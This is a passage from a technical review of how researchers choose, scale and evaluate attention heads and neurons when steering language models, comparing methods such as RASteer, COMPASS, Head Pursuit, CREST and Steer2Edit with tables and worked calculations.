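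A detection score can therefore predict causal effect. This makes sense in the first layer, where neurons respond almost directly to individual tokens and every later layer can use their output. The comparison somewhat favours correlation, because Huang and colleagues computed it on the test inputs, while GPT-4's score came from general text. The experiment also measures the effect of giving neurons another prompt's activations, which is different from amplifying them.

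### Detecting correctness and steering towards it

Detection has been a less reliable guide when the aim is to make a model's answers correct. In *COMPASS*, Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy (2026) asked three models to answer mathematics problems without showing their work. They recorded each head's output at the end of the prompt and grouped the outputs by whether the model then answered correctly. The difference between the two groups' averages gives a correctness direction for each head. Steering moves the head's output along this direction by a set number of standard deviations.

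Such a direction exists for every head, so the researchers still had to choose heads. Their score predicts how the shift would affect the first word of the answer. Let $p_+(w)$ be the share of correct answers that begin with token $w$, $p_-(w)$ the same share for wrong answers, and $\delta$ the vector that steering a head by one standard deviation adds to the residual stream. The head's score is

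$$s = \sum_{w} \big(p_+(w) - p_-(w)\big)\,\delta \cdot u_w.$$

In Dutta and colleagues' example, correct answers tended to begin with "To" and wrong ones with a dollar sign, so a head scores well if steering it raises "To" and lowers the dollar sign. They describe the chosen heads as causal, but the score is a direct contribution. They measure the causal effect only afterwards, when they steer the top eight heads.

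The table compares COMPASS with Inference-Time Intervention, which steers the heads whose outputs best separate correct from incorrect cases. GSM8K is a set of primary-school word problems.

| Model | Benchmark | No steering | Inference-Time Intervention | COMPASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | GSM8K | 66.8% | 73.8% | 83.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 42.4% | 23.6% | 45.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 76.2% | 71.9% | 89.8% |
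| Qwen3-4B | MATH-500 | 55.2% | 30.6% | 77.8% |
| Gemma4-12B | GSM8K | 49.4% | 22.3% | 88.0% |
| Gemma4-12B | MATH-500 | 68.4% | 30.3% | 79.8% |

Steering the best detectors lowered accuracy in five of these six cases and, on a third benchmark, for all three models. COMPASS improved accuracy in every case. But the methods differ in more than their choice of heads. Inference-Time Intervention also steers along directions learned by probes, so its failures could come from the directions as well as the heads.

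A control with random heads better isolates the effect of which heads are chosen. On MATH-500, steering the eight selected heads of Llama gave 45.0% accuracy, while steering eight random heads from the same layer, each along its own correctness direction, gave 41.1%. Accuracy without steering was 40.8% (42.4% in the main results, with the difference unexplained). The selected heads were more useful, though their gain over no steering corresponds to only 21 of the 500 problems. I'd most like to see a test of eight heads from that layer chosen by detection, steered along the same kind of direction and with the same strength. This would show directly whether good detectors are worse choices than heads with a large direct contribution.

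COMPASS chose its heads from the last layer of Llama and the last two layers of Qwen, where direct contributions should be most informative. Only one feed-forward block and the final normalisation come between a head in the last layer and the logits, so little can alter its contribution. Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that their score ranks heads reliably within a layer but not across layers, because it leaves out later transformations. RASteer has the same problem because it uses direct contributions to compare heads from all layers.

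The improvement also seems to depend on a change in how the model answers. The steered models tended to begin with "To" and briefly work through the problem, even though the prompt asked for a direct answer. Llama's answers on GSM8K grew from 93 to 143 tokens on average. Steering a single head raised its accuracy from 65.0% to 75.1%, and reversing the direction at the selected heads lowered it to 46.8%. The heads clearly affect the answer, but they may do so by making the model write out its reasoning, without carrying much information about whether that reasoning is right. Forcing the first word to be "To", without steering any heads, would help test this.

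*On Reasoning Correctness Directions* removes this possible shortcut by training a small model that always writes out its steps. The model has 3 million parameters and 22 attention heads. It solves about 71% of problems that require combining six numbers to reach a target, and it can go back to an earlier state when an attempt fails. Probes could predict whether its final answer would be correct, with an AUROC that rose to about 0.94 towards the end of the solution.

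Steering along these directions had almost no benefit. In the main comparison of attention heads, the most successful settings corrected 5 of 256 answers, but one of them made 4 other answers wrong and another made 3 wrong. Steering all 22 heads along probe directions corrected 3 answers and made 7 others wrong. Even a vector that the researchers optimised to make correct answers more likely didn't help consistently.

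This weakens the study's comparison between selected and random heads. If steering doesn't work with any set of heads, we can't use the comparison to judge which ranking is better. The probe results may also arise because the model has already written most of the steps that determine the answer by the time it nears the end of a solution, so a head can reflect whether those steps are right without being able to change them.

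### Effects that depend on other components

Patching has its own difficulty, because the effect of one head depends on what the rest of the model is doing. Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, analyse this using causal mediation analysis, a framework for dividing an effect among the paths it takes. Write $Y(a)$ for the output on the clean prompt, $Y(a')$ for the output on the corrupted one, and $Y(a, M(a'))$ for the output on the clean prompt when head $M$ has its corrupted activation. Breaking the head in the clean run gives the natural indirect effect, and restoring it in the corrupted run gives the pure indirect effect:

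$$\text{NIE} = Y(a) - Y(a, M(a')), \qquad \text{PIE} = Y(a', M(a)) - Y(a').$$

The interaction, $\text{INT} = \text{NIE} - \text{PIE}$, measures how much the head's effect depends on whether the rest of the model is processing the clean or the corrupted prompt. Suppose the right token leads by 4 logits on the clean prompt and by 0 on the corrupted one. Breaking the head on the clean prompt lowers the lead to 3.6, so the NIE is 0.4. Restoring it on the corrupted prompt raises the lead to 1.5, so the PIE is 1.5 and the interaction is −1.1. The head has less effect when the rest of the model is processing the clean prompt, as we'd expect if another head can do the same job.

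Vaidvanathan and colleagues find this pattern in GPT-2 Small. The model reads a sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". Heads called name movers copy the right name to the output, and backup name movers take over when the name movers are switched off. The backups have a low NIE because of negative interactions, so a ranking by NIE places them near the bottom.

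Ranking by PIE misses other heads in this circuit, such as those that detect that a name has appeared before and those that pass on information about the previous token. Restoring one of these heads in a corrupted run has almost no effect, because its output is useful only when other heads are also processing the clean prompt. The same head can therefore seem essential in one ranking and irrelevant in the other.

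How much the rankings differ depends on the prompts. Vaidvanathan and colleagues compared the rankings of all heads using a rank correlation, which equals 1 when the order is identical. In GPT-2 Small, it was 0.996 when the corrupted prompt only changed a word from singular to plural, and 0.919 when it swapped the two names. With a more heavily altered prompt for the name task, it dropped to 0.509, and in GPT-2 Medium it was 0.15. They prove an upper limit on the interaction, which depends on how far the change of prompt moves the head's output, how far it moves everything that bypasses the head, and how strongly the later layers curve in response.

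This is somewhat reassuring for the parentheses experiment, where the altered prompts differed from the originals by one parenthesis token and sometimes the number, so the two directions of patching may have agreed fairly well. But Rai and colleagues measured only the effect of breaking heads, so we can't check whether they did.

*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) explains that methods that alter one cause and check whether the output changes miss cases where several causes are each sufficient. Patching may therefore assign all of these causes a low effect.

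This matters less for amplification than for explaining how a model works. If two heads each raise the right token enough to produce the answer alone, RASteer can give both a good score, and scaling either one increases the token's lead. So a head can be worth amplifying even if the model would answer just as well without it. Dormant backups are harder to find because they also score poorly on direct contributions.

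Interactions also make a group's effect hard to predict from the effects of its members. When Vaidvanathan and colleagues replaced the outputs of all 144 heads in GPT-2 Small with their outputs on the corrupted prompt, the right name's lead fell by 3.68 logits. Replacing only the 26 heads of the known circuit lowered it by about 4.7. Replacing the other 118 heads as well therefore made the drop about 1 logit smaller.

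In *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models*, Yan, Wei and colleagues (2026) intervened on two components of GPT-2 Small at once and subtracted the sum of their separate effects from the joint effect. The result would be zero if the effects simply added up. For pairs of attention heads on a gender-bias dataset, the scale of the deviations runs from −0.0004 to 0.0048. For pairs of feed-forward layers on another dataset, it runs from −36.8 to 10.9. Because the datasets and metrics differ, we can't conclude from these figures that feed-forward layers interact more strongly. But since the effects don't simply add up, the components with the largest separate effects won't necessarily make the most effective set.

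### Choosing components together

One way around this is a greedy search, which picks the best single component, then the component that adds most to it, and so on. This accounts for interactions with the components already chosen, but each step requires testing all the remaining ones. Yan and colleagues replace the search with an optimisation over all components at once. Each component $i$ has a mask $m_i$, and its output becomes

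$$\bar h_i = (1 - m_i)\,f_i(\bar g_i) + m_i\,h'_i,$$

where $f_i(\bar g_i)$ is what the component computes from its current input and $h'_i$ is its stored output from another prompt. A mask of 0 leaves the component alone, and a mask of 1 replaces its output completely. During the optimisation the masks can take values in between, so gradient descent can adjust them all together. A penalty gradually pushes them towards 0 or 1 and limits how many components remain selected.

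Yan and colleagues report that, on a gender-bias task with GPT-2 Medium, this method was 229 times as fast as greedy search and performed nearly as well. It was also 1.76 times as fast as scoring each component separately and taking the top $k$, and it found a better set. Joint selection can therefore account for interactions and still take less compute than measuring every component's effect individually.

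Nam and colleagues use a similar idea to classify attention heads in Causal Head Gating, a method they introduced in 2025. They multiply each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1 and train all the gates together to improve the model's predictions on a task, leaving the model's weights unchanged. They train the gates once with slight pressure to open and once with slight pressure to close. A head is facilitating if its gate stays open under both pressures, interfering if its gate closes under both, and irrelevant if its gate opens under one and closes under the other.

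These categories distinguish heads that interfere with the task from heads that have no effect on it. A head with a low F1 could be either kind. RASteer leaves both at their normal strength, although a developer could turn down the interfering ones. The categories are less informative about redundant heads. If two heads do the same work, pressure to close the gates may leave either one open, so which one counts as facilitating can depend on the details of the optimisation.

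Neither method directly identifies heads to amplify, because masks replace heads' outputs and gates only reduce them. But a researcher could easily adapt the approach by multiplying each head's output by $1 + (\alpha - 1)m_i$ and optimising the masks to increase the correct token's lead over the highest-scoring incorrect token on all four parenthesis sub-tasks. This would select a set of heads for their combined effect when amplified, including any influence on later components. It would also need more varied training prompts than RASteer's, because masks fitted to prompts that differ only in a three-digit number could easily depend on features those prompts share.

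## How many components to change, how strongly, and at what cost

After ranking the components, researchers still have to decide how many to change and by how much. Amplifying too few heads may not correct the error, while amplifying too many, or too strongly, may damage the model's other abilities. Researchers often call a good compromise "selective", but they use the word in three ways.

### Three meanings of "selective"

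A selective component has high precision, so it rarely promotes a wrong token. An intervention can be selective because it changes only a few components or because it has few side effects. These three properties often don't occur together, so amplifying a few precise heads may not be the safest intervention.

Changing only a few components can have large side effects. In *Head Pursuit*, Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025) tried to damage Mistral-7B's answers to trivia questions about countries without affecting its other answers. One of their rankings used each attention head's average logit for country names. When they reversed the sign of the top eight heads' outputs (0.8% of all heads), the model's performance fell equally on the country questions and on the rest.

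Changing many components can have few side effects. AurA dampens every unit that detects toxic language better than chance, but it raised MPT-7B's perplexity only slightly.

High precision doesn't guarantee few side effects, because precision depends on the prompts used to measure it. A head might promote `))))` on exactly the right parentheses prompts and also help copy names in ordinary prose. Its precision on the parentheses prompts would be perfect, but doubling its output at every token would change how the model writes about people. Higher precision may still be associated with fewer side effects. *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers* (2026) cites earlier findings that changing units with a single clear meaning does less unintended damage, but also that interpretability only weakly predicts how useful a unit is for steering.

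### RASteer's side effects on other code

RASteer mostly amplifies heads with low precision, so it may have side effects. Rai and colleagues checked for them with HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems, each scored by whether the model's program passes its tests. They amplified the top 20 heads from the parentheses ranking and always took the most likely next token. The last column converts their percentages into numbers of problems.

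| Model | Before | After | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama-7b | 30.48% | 29.87% | 50 → 49 |
| Llama2-7b | 11.58% | 17.07% | 19 → 28 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 10.36% | 10.97% | 17 → 18 |

The changes for CodeLlama and Pythia amount to one problem each. With up to 60 heads, both models declined by 1–1.5%, or about two problems. Rai and colleagues take this as a sign that broader interventions may have adverse effects, but a difference of one or two problems is far too small to establish that.

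These are also net changes. CodeLlama might have failed one problem it used to solve, or failed eleven and solved ten new ones. In the second case, a 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy would run from about −6 to +5 percentage points. The test rules out a collapse in coding ability, but it could easily miss a loss of a few points.

Llama 2's gain of nine problems is more interesting, but how strong the evidence is also depends on how many problems changed in each direction. If the model solved nine new problems and lost none, chance would produce a result that lopsided about once in 250 tries. If it solved 20 new ones and lost 11, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 15% of the time. Rai and colleagues don't report these counts. They also tried several numbers of heads, and 20 heads worked best for Llama 2, which makes the gain look larger than it would on new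 problems.

Using 20 heads was a fairly demanding test, since five were enough to correct CodeLlama and Pythia on parentheses. But the paper gives the multiplier for HumanEval only as a range from 1.1 to 2.0, so it's unclear whether these runs used the values that had corrected the parentheses. It also reports no HumanEval results for the GPT-2 models, which couldn't solve any of the problems even before the intervention. GPT-2 XL had one of the largest improvements on parentheses, but HumanEval can't detect any abilities it lost as a result.

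Perplexity on ordinary code and prose would be a more sensitive measure. It uses the probability of every token, so it can reveal changes too small to affect whether a program passes, and it would also work for GPT-2.

### From eight heads to more than a third

Other researchers have chosen very different numbers of components. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2025) introduced the CREST method in *Understanding and Steering the Cognitive Behaviors of Reasoning Models at Test-Time*, and it worked best with about 38% of all heads. Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, often needed only 4 to 32 individual coordinates of the heads' outputs.

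| Method | Models | Task | Ranking | Change | Number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RASteer | seven, up to 7 billion parameters | closing parentheses | accuracy on sub-tasks, then F1 | multiply output by 1.1 to 2.0 | 5–10 heads in most models |
| Head Pursuit | Mistral-7B | country questions, toxic text | share of output explained by the concept's tokens | reverse the sign | 8–32 heads (0.8–3%) |
| CREST | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5B and 7B | competition mathematics | accuracy of a probe | remove one direction | 38% of heads |
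| Distributed Sparse Interventions | Qwen3 8B, Gemma 3 4B, Llama 3.2 3B | 12 short tasks, such as translating a word | estimated effect, then joint refinement | add a separate amount to each | often 4–32 coordinates |

The main ranking in Head Pursuit orders heads by how much of their output concerns the concept. Basile and colleagues approximate a head's outputs on many questions as a weighted sum of the unembedding vectors for country names. They typically take 50 steps, each time adding the vector that best matches the unexplained part of the outputs and recalculating all the weights. The score is the share of the variance in the head's outputs that this reconstruction explains.

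A head whose output represents countries along with many other things can have a high average logit for country names, but those names alone will explain its output poorly. The score is therefore more like precision than the average logit is. Ranking heads by the score also led to fewer side effects. When Basile and colleagues reversed eight or more heads from this ranking, answers about countries got noticeably worse, while other answers declined more gradually. Reversing random sets of heads from the same layers had no significant effect.

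They used the same method to make Mistral-7B's writing less toxic. The table gives the number of toxic outputs relative to the unmodified model's, on ordinary sentence openings (RealToxicityPrompts) and on prompts written to provoke toxic replies (TET).

| Heads reversed | RealToxicityPrompts | TET |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 16 | 0.67 | 0.68 |
| 32 | 0.66 | 0.49 |

Reversing 16 heads worked almost as well as reversing 32 on the first set of prompts, but clearly worse on the second, TET. The best number of heads can therefore depend on the test data, even with the same model and method. The extra heads mattered on TET, because reversing 32 random heads left 95% of the toxic outputs.

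CREST is designed to shorten the reasoning a model writes before its answer. Zhang and colleagues split the reasoning into steps at each blank line and label a step "non-linear" if it contains a word such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", which often introduces a check or a change of approach. They train a probe on each head to recognise such steps. While the model writes, CREST removes the part of each chosen head's output that lies along the average non-linear direction, then rescales the output to its original length.

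On 90 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 40 both with and without CREST, but generated 31% fewer tokens with it. With CREST, the 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 16 to 18 correct answers and generated 21% fewer tokens. Zhang and colleagues also used these problems to choose the figure of 38%, so it may be partly fitted to them. In an earlier experiment, they steered only the top 7% of heads, which was enough to change the number of non-linear steps. Steering the bottom 7% had little effect.

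Such a broad intervention did no visible harm to performance on other reasoning tasks. Zhang and colleagues calibrated CREST only on mathematics problems, but a 32-billion-parameter model also improved from 56.3% to 59.3% on programming and from 32.3% to 40.9% on graduate-level science questions. This isn't a full test of side effects, because unnecessary digressions could hurt performance on all of these tasks. A task that requires the model to reconsider its first idea would be a harder test.

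CREST changes many heads, but only at one token per reasoning step. The 1.5-billion-parameter model averaged about 5,500 tokens and 23 steps on MATH-500 problems, so CREST intervenes on roughly one token in 240. RASteer scales its heads at every token, so with 20 heads it intervenes far more often than CREST does with several hundred.

### Small sets and the layers they occupy

Ernst and colleagues change units smaller than heads. Each unit, which they call a neuron, is a single coordinate of a head's output before the model projects it into the residual stream, and each head has 128 or 256 of them. To make a model do a task without examples, such as translating an English word into French, they first compare its activations on prompts with ten examples and prompts with none. They then use a gradient-based estimate to pick the coordinates whose usual change between the two kinds of prompt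 should most increase the right token's logit. They repeatedly adjust which coordinates to change and how strongly, recalculating the effects with the current changes in place.

With 64 coordinates, average accuracy was between 0.86 and 0.98, depending on the model and the type of task. Using thousands of coordinates raised it only to between 0.89 and 0.99. Small sets worked much better when spread over several layers than when they all came from one, but with 64 or more coordinates, a single layer was enough.

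A good small set may be easier to find when every layer is available, but the difference could also come from which layer was used. Ernst and colleagues always took the single-layer sets from one third of the way through the model, whereas the freely chosen coordinates were mostly in middle and later layers. Small single-layer sets might do better if the researchers could choose the layer.

Longer text also required changing many more coordinates. On AxBench, a benchmark that tests whether a model can work a given concept into its answers, Ernst and colleagues could reduce the set to 1,024 coordinates without losing performance, but smaller sets did worse. This makes sense because only the first token of the answer counts in the translation task, while an AxBench answer has to express the concept, follow the instruction and remain fluent.

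### Trading breadth against strength

The papers disagree about how many components to change partly because they change them by different amounts. Head Pursuit reverses the sign of a head's contribution, from $h$ to $-h$, which is a change of $-2h$. RASteer's multipliers change the contribution by between $0.1h$ and $h$. Because Head Pursuit changes each head 2 to 20 times as much, we expect it to need fewer heads for a comparable effect.

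The margin condition for RASteer shows the trade-off. Suppose the right token trails its rival by 3 logits, and every available head favours the right token by 0.5. Scaling $k$ heads by $\alpha$ then corrects the answer when

$$(\alpha - 1)\cdot 0.5\,k > 3.$$

Suppose also that the heads' output vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. The residual stream then moves by $(\alpha-1)\sqrt{k}$.

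| Multiplier $\alpha$ | Heads needed | Distance the stream moves |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 7 | 2.6 |
| 1.5 | 13 | 1.8 |
| 1.1 | 61 | 0.8 |

Slightly amplifying 61 heads corrects the answer and moves the residual stream less than a third as far as doubling seven heads does. If a smaller movement disturbs later components less, the broader intervention should have fewer side effects.

Real heads aren't equally useful, which limits this advantage. Each new head will tend to add less margin further down the ranking, and some heads will promote the wrong token. Adding 50 heads to the first five brings little benefit if those five contribute most of the margin, as may be the case for GPT-2 XL on parentheses. But if hundreds of heads contribute a little each, stopping at five leaves most of the possible effect unused. A poor ranking can produce the same pattern by mixing useful and harmful heads,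 so the best number of heads to change depends on the quality of the ranking as well as how the model works.

Using one multiplier for every component can also make an intervention less effective. Ernst and colleagues examined the 16 coordinates with the largest estimated benefit for translating into French in Llama 3.2, but some lowered the right token's logit, and pairs of coordinates worked best when each had its own strength. On six tasks in which the answer wasn't already in the prompt, 64 coordinates with a shared strength gave this model an average accuracy of 0.66, compared with 0.89 after refinement. Refinement also changes which coordinates are in the set, so individual strengths account for only part of this gain.

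### Setting the strength component by component

*Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly against uniform steering. Adding one steering vector to the residual stream treats every token and component alike, although often only a small and varied set of components governs the behaviour. The vector can therefore interfere with unrelated features, especially when it is strong. Steering while the model runs is also awkward, because fast inference software usually expects a fixed sequence of calculations.

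Steer2Edit uses the steering vector to decide how to edit each head and feed-forward neuron. For each component, it computes the cosine between the steering vector $v$ and the component's average output:

$$g_i = \cos(v_i, W_i\mu_i),$$

where $W_i$ is the component's output matrix and $\mu_i$ its average input. A positive $g_i$ means that the component tends to push towards the desired behaviour, and a negative one that it pushes away. The strength of the edit is

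$$\lambda_i = \operatorname{sign}(g_i)\,\frac{\max(|g_i| - \rho\eta,\,0)}{\rho(1-\eta)}.$$

The setting $\rho$ limits the overall size of the edits, and $\eta$ determines how many components stay unchanged. With $\rho = 0.5$ and $\eta = 0.4$, for example, the method does not change any component whose cosine is between −0.2 and 0.2.

| Cosine $g_i$ | Edit strength $\lambda_i$ |
|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.0 |
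| 0.23 | 0.1 |
| 0.10 | 0 |
| −0.35 | −0.5 |

One formula thus determines both how many components to change and how strongly. A component that barely passes the cutoff gets only a tiny edit, so there is no sharp jump at the cutoff. In RASteer, by contrast, the twentieth head might get the full multiplier while the twenty-first gets none. AurA similarly avoids the jump by dampening each unit according to its AUROC.

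The edit also depends on the input. Let $\hat v_i$ be the steering vector scaled to length 1, and $\hat k_i$ the vector $W_i^\top v_i$ scaled to length 1. Steer2Edit adds $\lambda_i \hat v_i \hat k_i^\top$ to the component's matrix, so for an input $h_i$ the output changes by

$$\lambda_i\,(\hat k_i \cdot h_i)\,\hat v_i.$$

This change always lies along the steering direction, and it is largest for inputs where the component already wrote strongly along that direction. The edits are permanent and add no computation when the model runs.

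Sun and colleagues report that, at equal performance on other tasks, Steer2Edit beat the strongest steering baseline by 17.2% on safety, 9.8% on truthfulness and 12.2% on shortening the model's reasoning. This supports editing components individually. However, Steer2Edit's effect varies with both the component and the input, while uniform steering adds the same vector whatever the input, so the figures don't show how much each difference contributed.

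The cosine also ignores the size of a component's output. Sun and colleagues chose this deliberately, because outputs vary greatly in size between layers. But a component that writes a small, well-aligned vector gets the same edit strength as one that writes a large vector in the same direction, even if only the component with the larger output had much influence on the behaviour before the edit.

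### Completeness, selectivity and reliability

Researchers can account for side effects by comparing interventions at equal performance on other tasks, or by combining the intended effect and the side effects in a single score. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies et al., 2024) introduces such a score for interventions that change one property in a model's representation. For example, a researcher might try to make the model treat the subject of "The boy with the keys locks the door" as plural without changing how it represents "keys".

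To check the result, Canby and colleagues train two validation probes on separate data. One reads the number of the subject, the target property $Z$, from the model's activations. The other reads the number of the nearby noun, a property $E$ that should stay the same. For a single sentence,

$$\text{completeness} = 1 - \delta(\hat P_Z, P_Z^*), \qquad \text{selectivity} = 1 - \frac{\delta(\hat P_E, P_E)}{m}.$$

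$\hat P$ is a probe's prediction after the intervention, $P_Z^*$ is the intended result, and $P_E$ is the original prediction for the other property. The distance $\delta$ is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities, and $m$ is the largest distance that the second probe's prediction could have moved. With $C$ and $S$ for the averages over all test sentences, the reliability of the intervention is

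$$R = \frac{2CS}{C+S}.$$

Suppose that after the intervention the first probe gives "plural" a probability of 0.9. The intended result was 1, so completeness is 0.9. If the second probe's probability that "keys" is plural falls from 0.8 to 0.6, it has moved by 0.2 out of a possible 0.8, so selectivity is 0.75. If these were the averages, reliability would be 0.82.

The table gives results for three methods in the last layer of BERT, an older language model, each at the strength that maximised its reliability.

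| Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |

INLP uses linear classifiers to delete a property from the activation, while AlterRep uses the same classifiers to push the activation to the property's opposite value. FGSM follows the gradient of a nonlinear probe. Stronger interventions were generally more complete, but beyond some point they became less selective. Gradient-based methods such as FGSM had the highest reliability in layers 1 to 9, and AlterRep had the highest in layers 10 to 12.

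INLP's low completeness may be partly due to the test. Canby and colleagues point out that an English sentence always has a singular or plural subject, so the probes never learned what an activation with no grammatical number looks like.

Like F1, reliability uses a harmonic mean to penalise extreme solutions. An intervention that changes nothing has perfect selectivity, but its completeness is near 0, and so its reliability is too. This penalty is larger than F1's penalty for a classifier that labels everything positive, which still scores 0.67 on a balanced set.

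The similarity is mostly limited to this formula. Precision and recall describe the same set of yes-or-no decisions and share a count of true positives, whereas completeness and selectivity come from different probes that measure different properties and share no such count. Selectivity also covers only the properties that the researcher checks. An intervention could scramble the tense of every sentence and still get a perfect selectivity score if the second probe measures only whether a noun is singular or plural.

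Selectivity also counts every change as a side effect, even a beneficial one. If we treated success on HumanEval as the property to preserve, the nine extra problems Llama 2 solved would count against RASteer. RASteer also calls a component "reliable" if it often promotes the right token, whereas reliability here describes an intervention.

*Inference Time Causal Probing in LLMs* (Khorasani, Salehkaleybar and colleagues, 2026) used the measure to test a method called HDMI. HDMI changes the activation directly to increase the gap between the logits of a target token and a rival, such as "are" and "is", without training a probe to find the direction. In the last layer, the best direction for a change of fixed size is the difference between the two tokens' unembedding vectors, $u_t - u_o$. Moving along $u_t$ alone can raise the rival's logit more than the target's. For example, if $u_t = (1,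 0)$ and $u_o = (2, 1)$, moving one unit along $u_t$ raises the target's logit by 1 and the rival's by 2.

On the same kind of agreement task, they obtained these scores:

| Model | Method | Completeness | Selectivity | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | HDMI | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.87 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | AlterRep | 0.95 | 0.65 | 0.77 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | FGSM | 0.58 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
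| Pythia-70M | HDMI | 0.93 | 0.85 | 0.89 |
| Pythia-70M | AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| Pythia-70M | FGSM | 0.44 | 1.00 | 0.61 |

HDMI had the highest reliability in both models. The two parts of the reliability score are also worth reporting separately, because the score alone doesn't show how a method failed. On Pythia, AlterRep scored 0.49. It almost always changed the subject's number but greatly disturbed the other property. FGSM scored 0.61, preserving the other property but usually failing to change the subject's number.

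HDMI requires the user to specify which token to raise and which to lower on each prompt, so it can't correct a model when nobody knows the right answer in advance. Khorasani and colleagues also choose where to intervene beforehand, so they don't test how many components to change. A developer could still adapt the measure for RASteer by defining completeness as the share of failed parentheses prompts that the intervention corrects, and selectivity as how little the next-token probabilities change on ordinary text. Calculating both for 5, 10, 20 and 60 heads at several multipliers would show how much each additional correction disturbs the model's predictions on ordinary text.

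## What the scores suggest about how language models distribute a task

The number of components worth changing depends partly on how the model divides the task among them. If five heads account for nearly all of the model's performance on the task, there is little reason to amplify sixty. Rai and colleagues argue from their scores that language models use many components to close parentheses, that most are unreliable, and that this is why the models make mistakes.

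### The argument and the counts behind it

Their argument has three premises:

1. Most components have both low precision and low recall. A few have high recall, but none has high precision.
2. The final logits are roughly the sum of what the components contribute.
3. Some components reliably favour the right token, even in models that get the answer wrong.

The scores suggest that many unselective components combine to produce a prediction, and that errors occur when the unreliable components outweigh the reliable ones.

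The first premise comes from plots of each head's and neuron's precision against its recall, averaged over the four sub-tasks. The plots show the same pattern in all seven models. For the third premise, Rai and colleagues counted the components that reach 70% accuracy on one sub-task and those that reach it on more than one.

| Model | Heads: one sub-task | Heads: more than one | Neurons: one sub-task | Neurons: more than one |
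|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 11 | 1 | 155 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 10 | 2 | 235 | 0 |
| GPT-2 Large | 18 | 4 | 365 | 1 |
| GPT-2 XL | 38 | 4 | 626 | 3 |
| Llama2-7b | 18 | 2 | 391 | 5 |
| CodeLlama-7b | 27 | 7 | 852 | 6 |
| Pythia-6.9b | 23 | 4 | 1,893 | 2 |

Only 24 of the 5,520 heads in these models are accurate on more than one sub-task, and they tend to be in the deeper layers. All but two of these are accurate on exactly two sub-tasks. L30H16 in GPT-2 XL is accurate on three, and L30H0 in CodeLlama on all four.

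The head L30H0 has a higher accuracy than CodeLlama as a whole, but the two accuracies come from different tests. The head only has to rank the right token above three others, whereas the model has to rank it above every other token in its vocabulary. L30H0 is also in the second-to-last layer, so it can use what earlier layers have computed. Rai and colleagues allow for this by describing such a head as the "prediction head" of a mechanism. L30H0 also promoted the right token on the more varied prompts that Miller and colleagues wrote, so its accuracy isn't specific to the prompts Rai and colleagues used.

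The head with the same number in Llama 2 is accurate only on two and three parentheses. It is probably the same head at an earlier stage, because CodeLlama is Llama 2 with further training on code. CodeLlama does far better than Llama 2 on four parentheses, so the extra training may have helped by improving a reliable head, though it may also have weakened unreliable ones.

The counts of accurate heads look too low for the rule that Rai and colleagues describe. A head that always ranks the same parenthesis token first should pass on exactly one sub-task. If each head's top-ranked token were random for each sub-task, about 68% of heads would pass on at least one, but the published figure is about 3%. Rai and colleagues probably applied a further condition, such as requiring the component to promote the token as well, but they don't mention one. If they did apply one, many more heads may rank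 the right token first than the table shows.

Rai and colleagues write that in most models the number of accurate components falls as the number of parentheses rises from one to four, in line with the models' accuracy. GPT-2 Large is an exception. It has seven accurate heads for four parentheses, where the model always fails, and only two for three parentheses, where it is right 88% of the time. Six of those seven heads are accurate on no other sub-task, so they may just promote `))))` on every prompt.

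### Neurons that change sign

A neuron can be accurate on two sub-tasks only if its coefficient changes sign, as it does for neuron 11 in layer 19 of CodeLlama. The coefficients of all 17 neurons in the last column of the table must therefore change sign. Rai and colleagues take sign changes as evidence that researchers shouldn't interpret a neuron only by the tokens with the highest logits in its projection.

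The evidence is stronger for the two Llama models, which contain 11 of the 17 neurons. In both models, neuron 11 in layer 19 is accurate on one and four parentheses. The Llama feed-forward layers can produce large negative coefficients, whereas GPT-2 and Pythia use the GELU activation function, whose output never falls below about −0.17, so their neurons can have only small negative coefficients. The accuracy score ignores the size of a contribution, so it would count a neuron as accurate even if its coefficient on those prompts were only −0.01.

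### What the missing precision means

The main evidence that components promote tokens unselectively is that none of them has high precision, but averaging over sub-tasks can hide selective components. The table shows how four made-up heads would appear in the plots, assuming a head gets a precision of 0 for any token it never promotes.

| Head | Average precision | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
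| Promotes `))))` exactly when it is right, and no other parenthesis token | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Promotes all four tokens on every prompt | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Promotes the right token and the one with one parenthesis fewer | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Lowers the wrong tokens and leaves the right one alone | 0 | 0 |

The first head is a perfect specialist, but it appears among the components with low precision and low recall. If the last head's largest logit is for an unrelated token, so that it doesn't promote the right one, it appears there too, although amplifying it would help. Plotting each sub-task separately would reveal the specialist. Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their approach may overlook components that suppress noise.

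A head that narrowed the choice to two tokens on every prompt would have a precision of 0.81, which most people would call high. Rai and colleagues found no such head, so the components with high recall must promote most of the parenthesis tokens much of the time.

Even this depends on the promotion threshold $\tau$. If no component has high precision at $\tau = 0.5$, that includes L30H0, although it nearly always ranks the right token above the other three.

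The four tokens are also closely related, which makes it hard for a component to promote one without the others. Suppose their unembedding vectors share a part $s$, so that $u_w = s + d_w$ for each token $w$. A component's contribution is then

$$h\cdot u_w = h\cdot s + h\cdot d_w.$$

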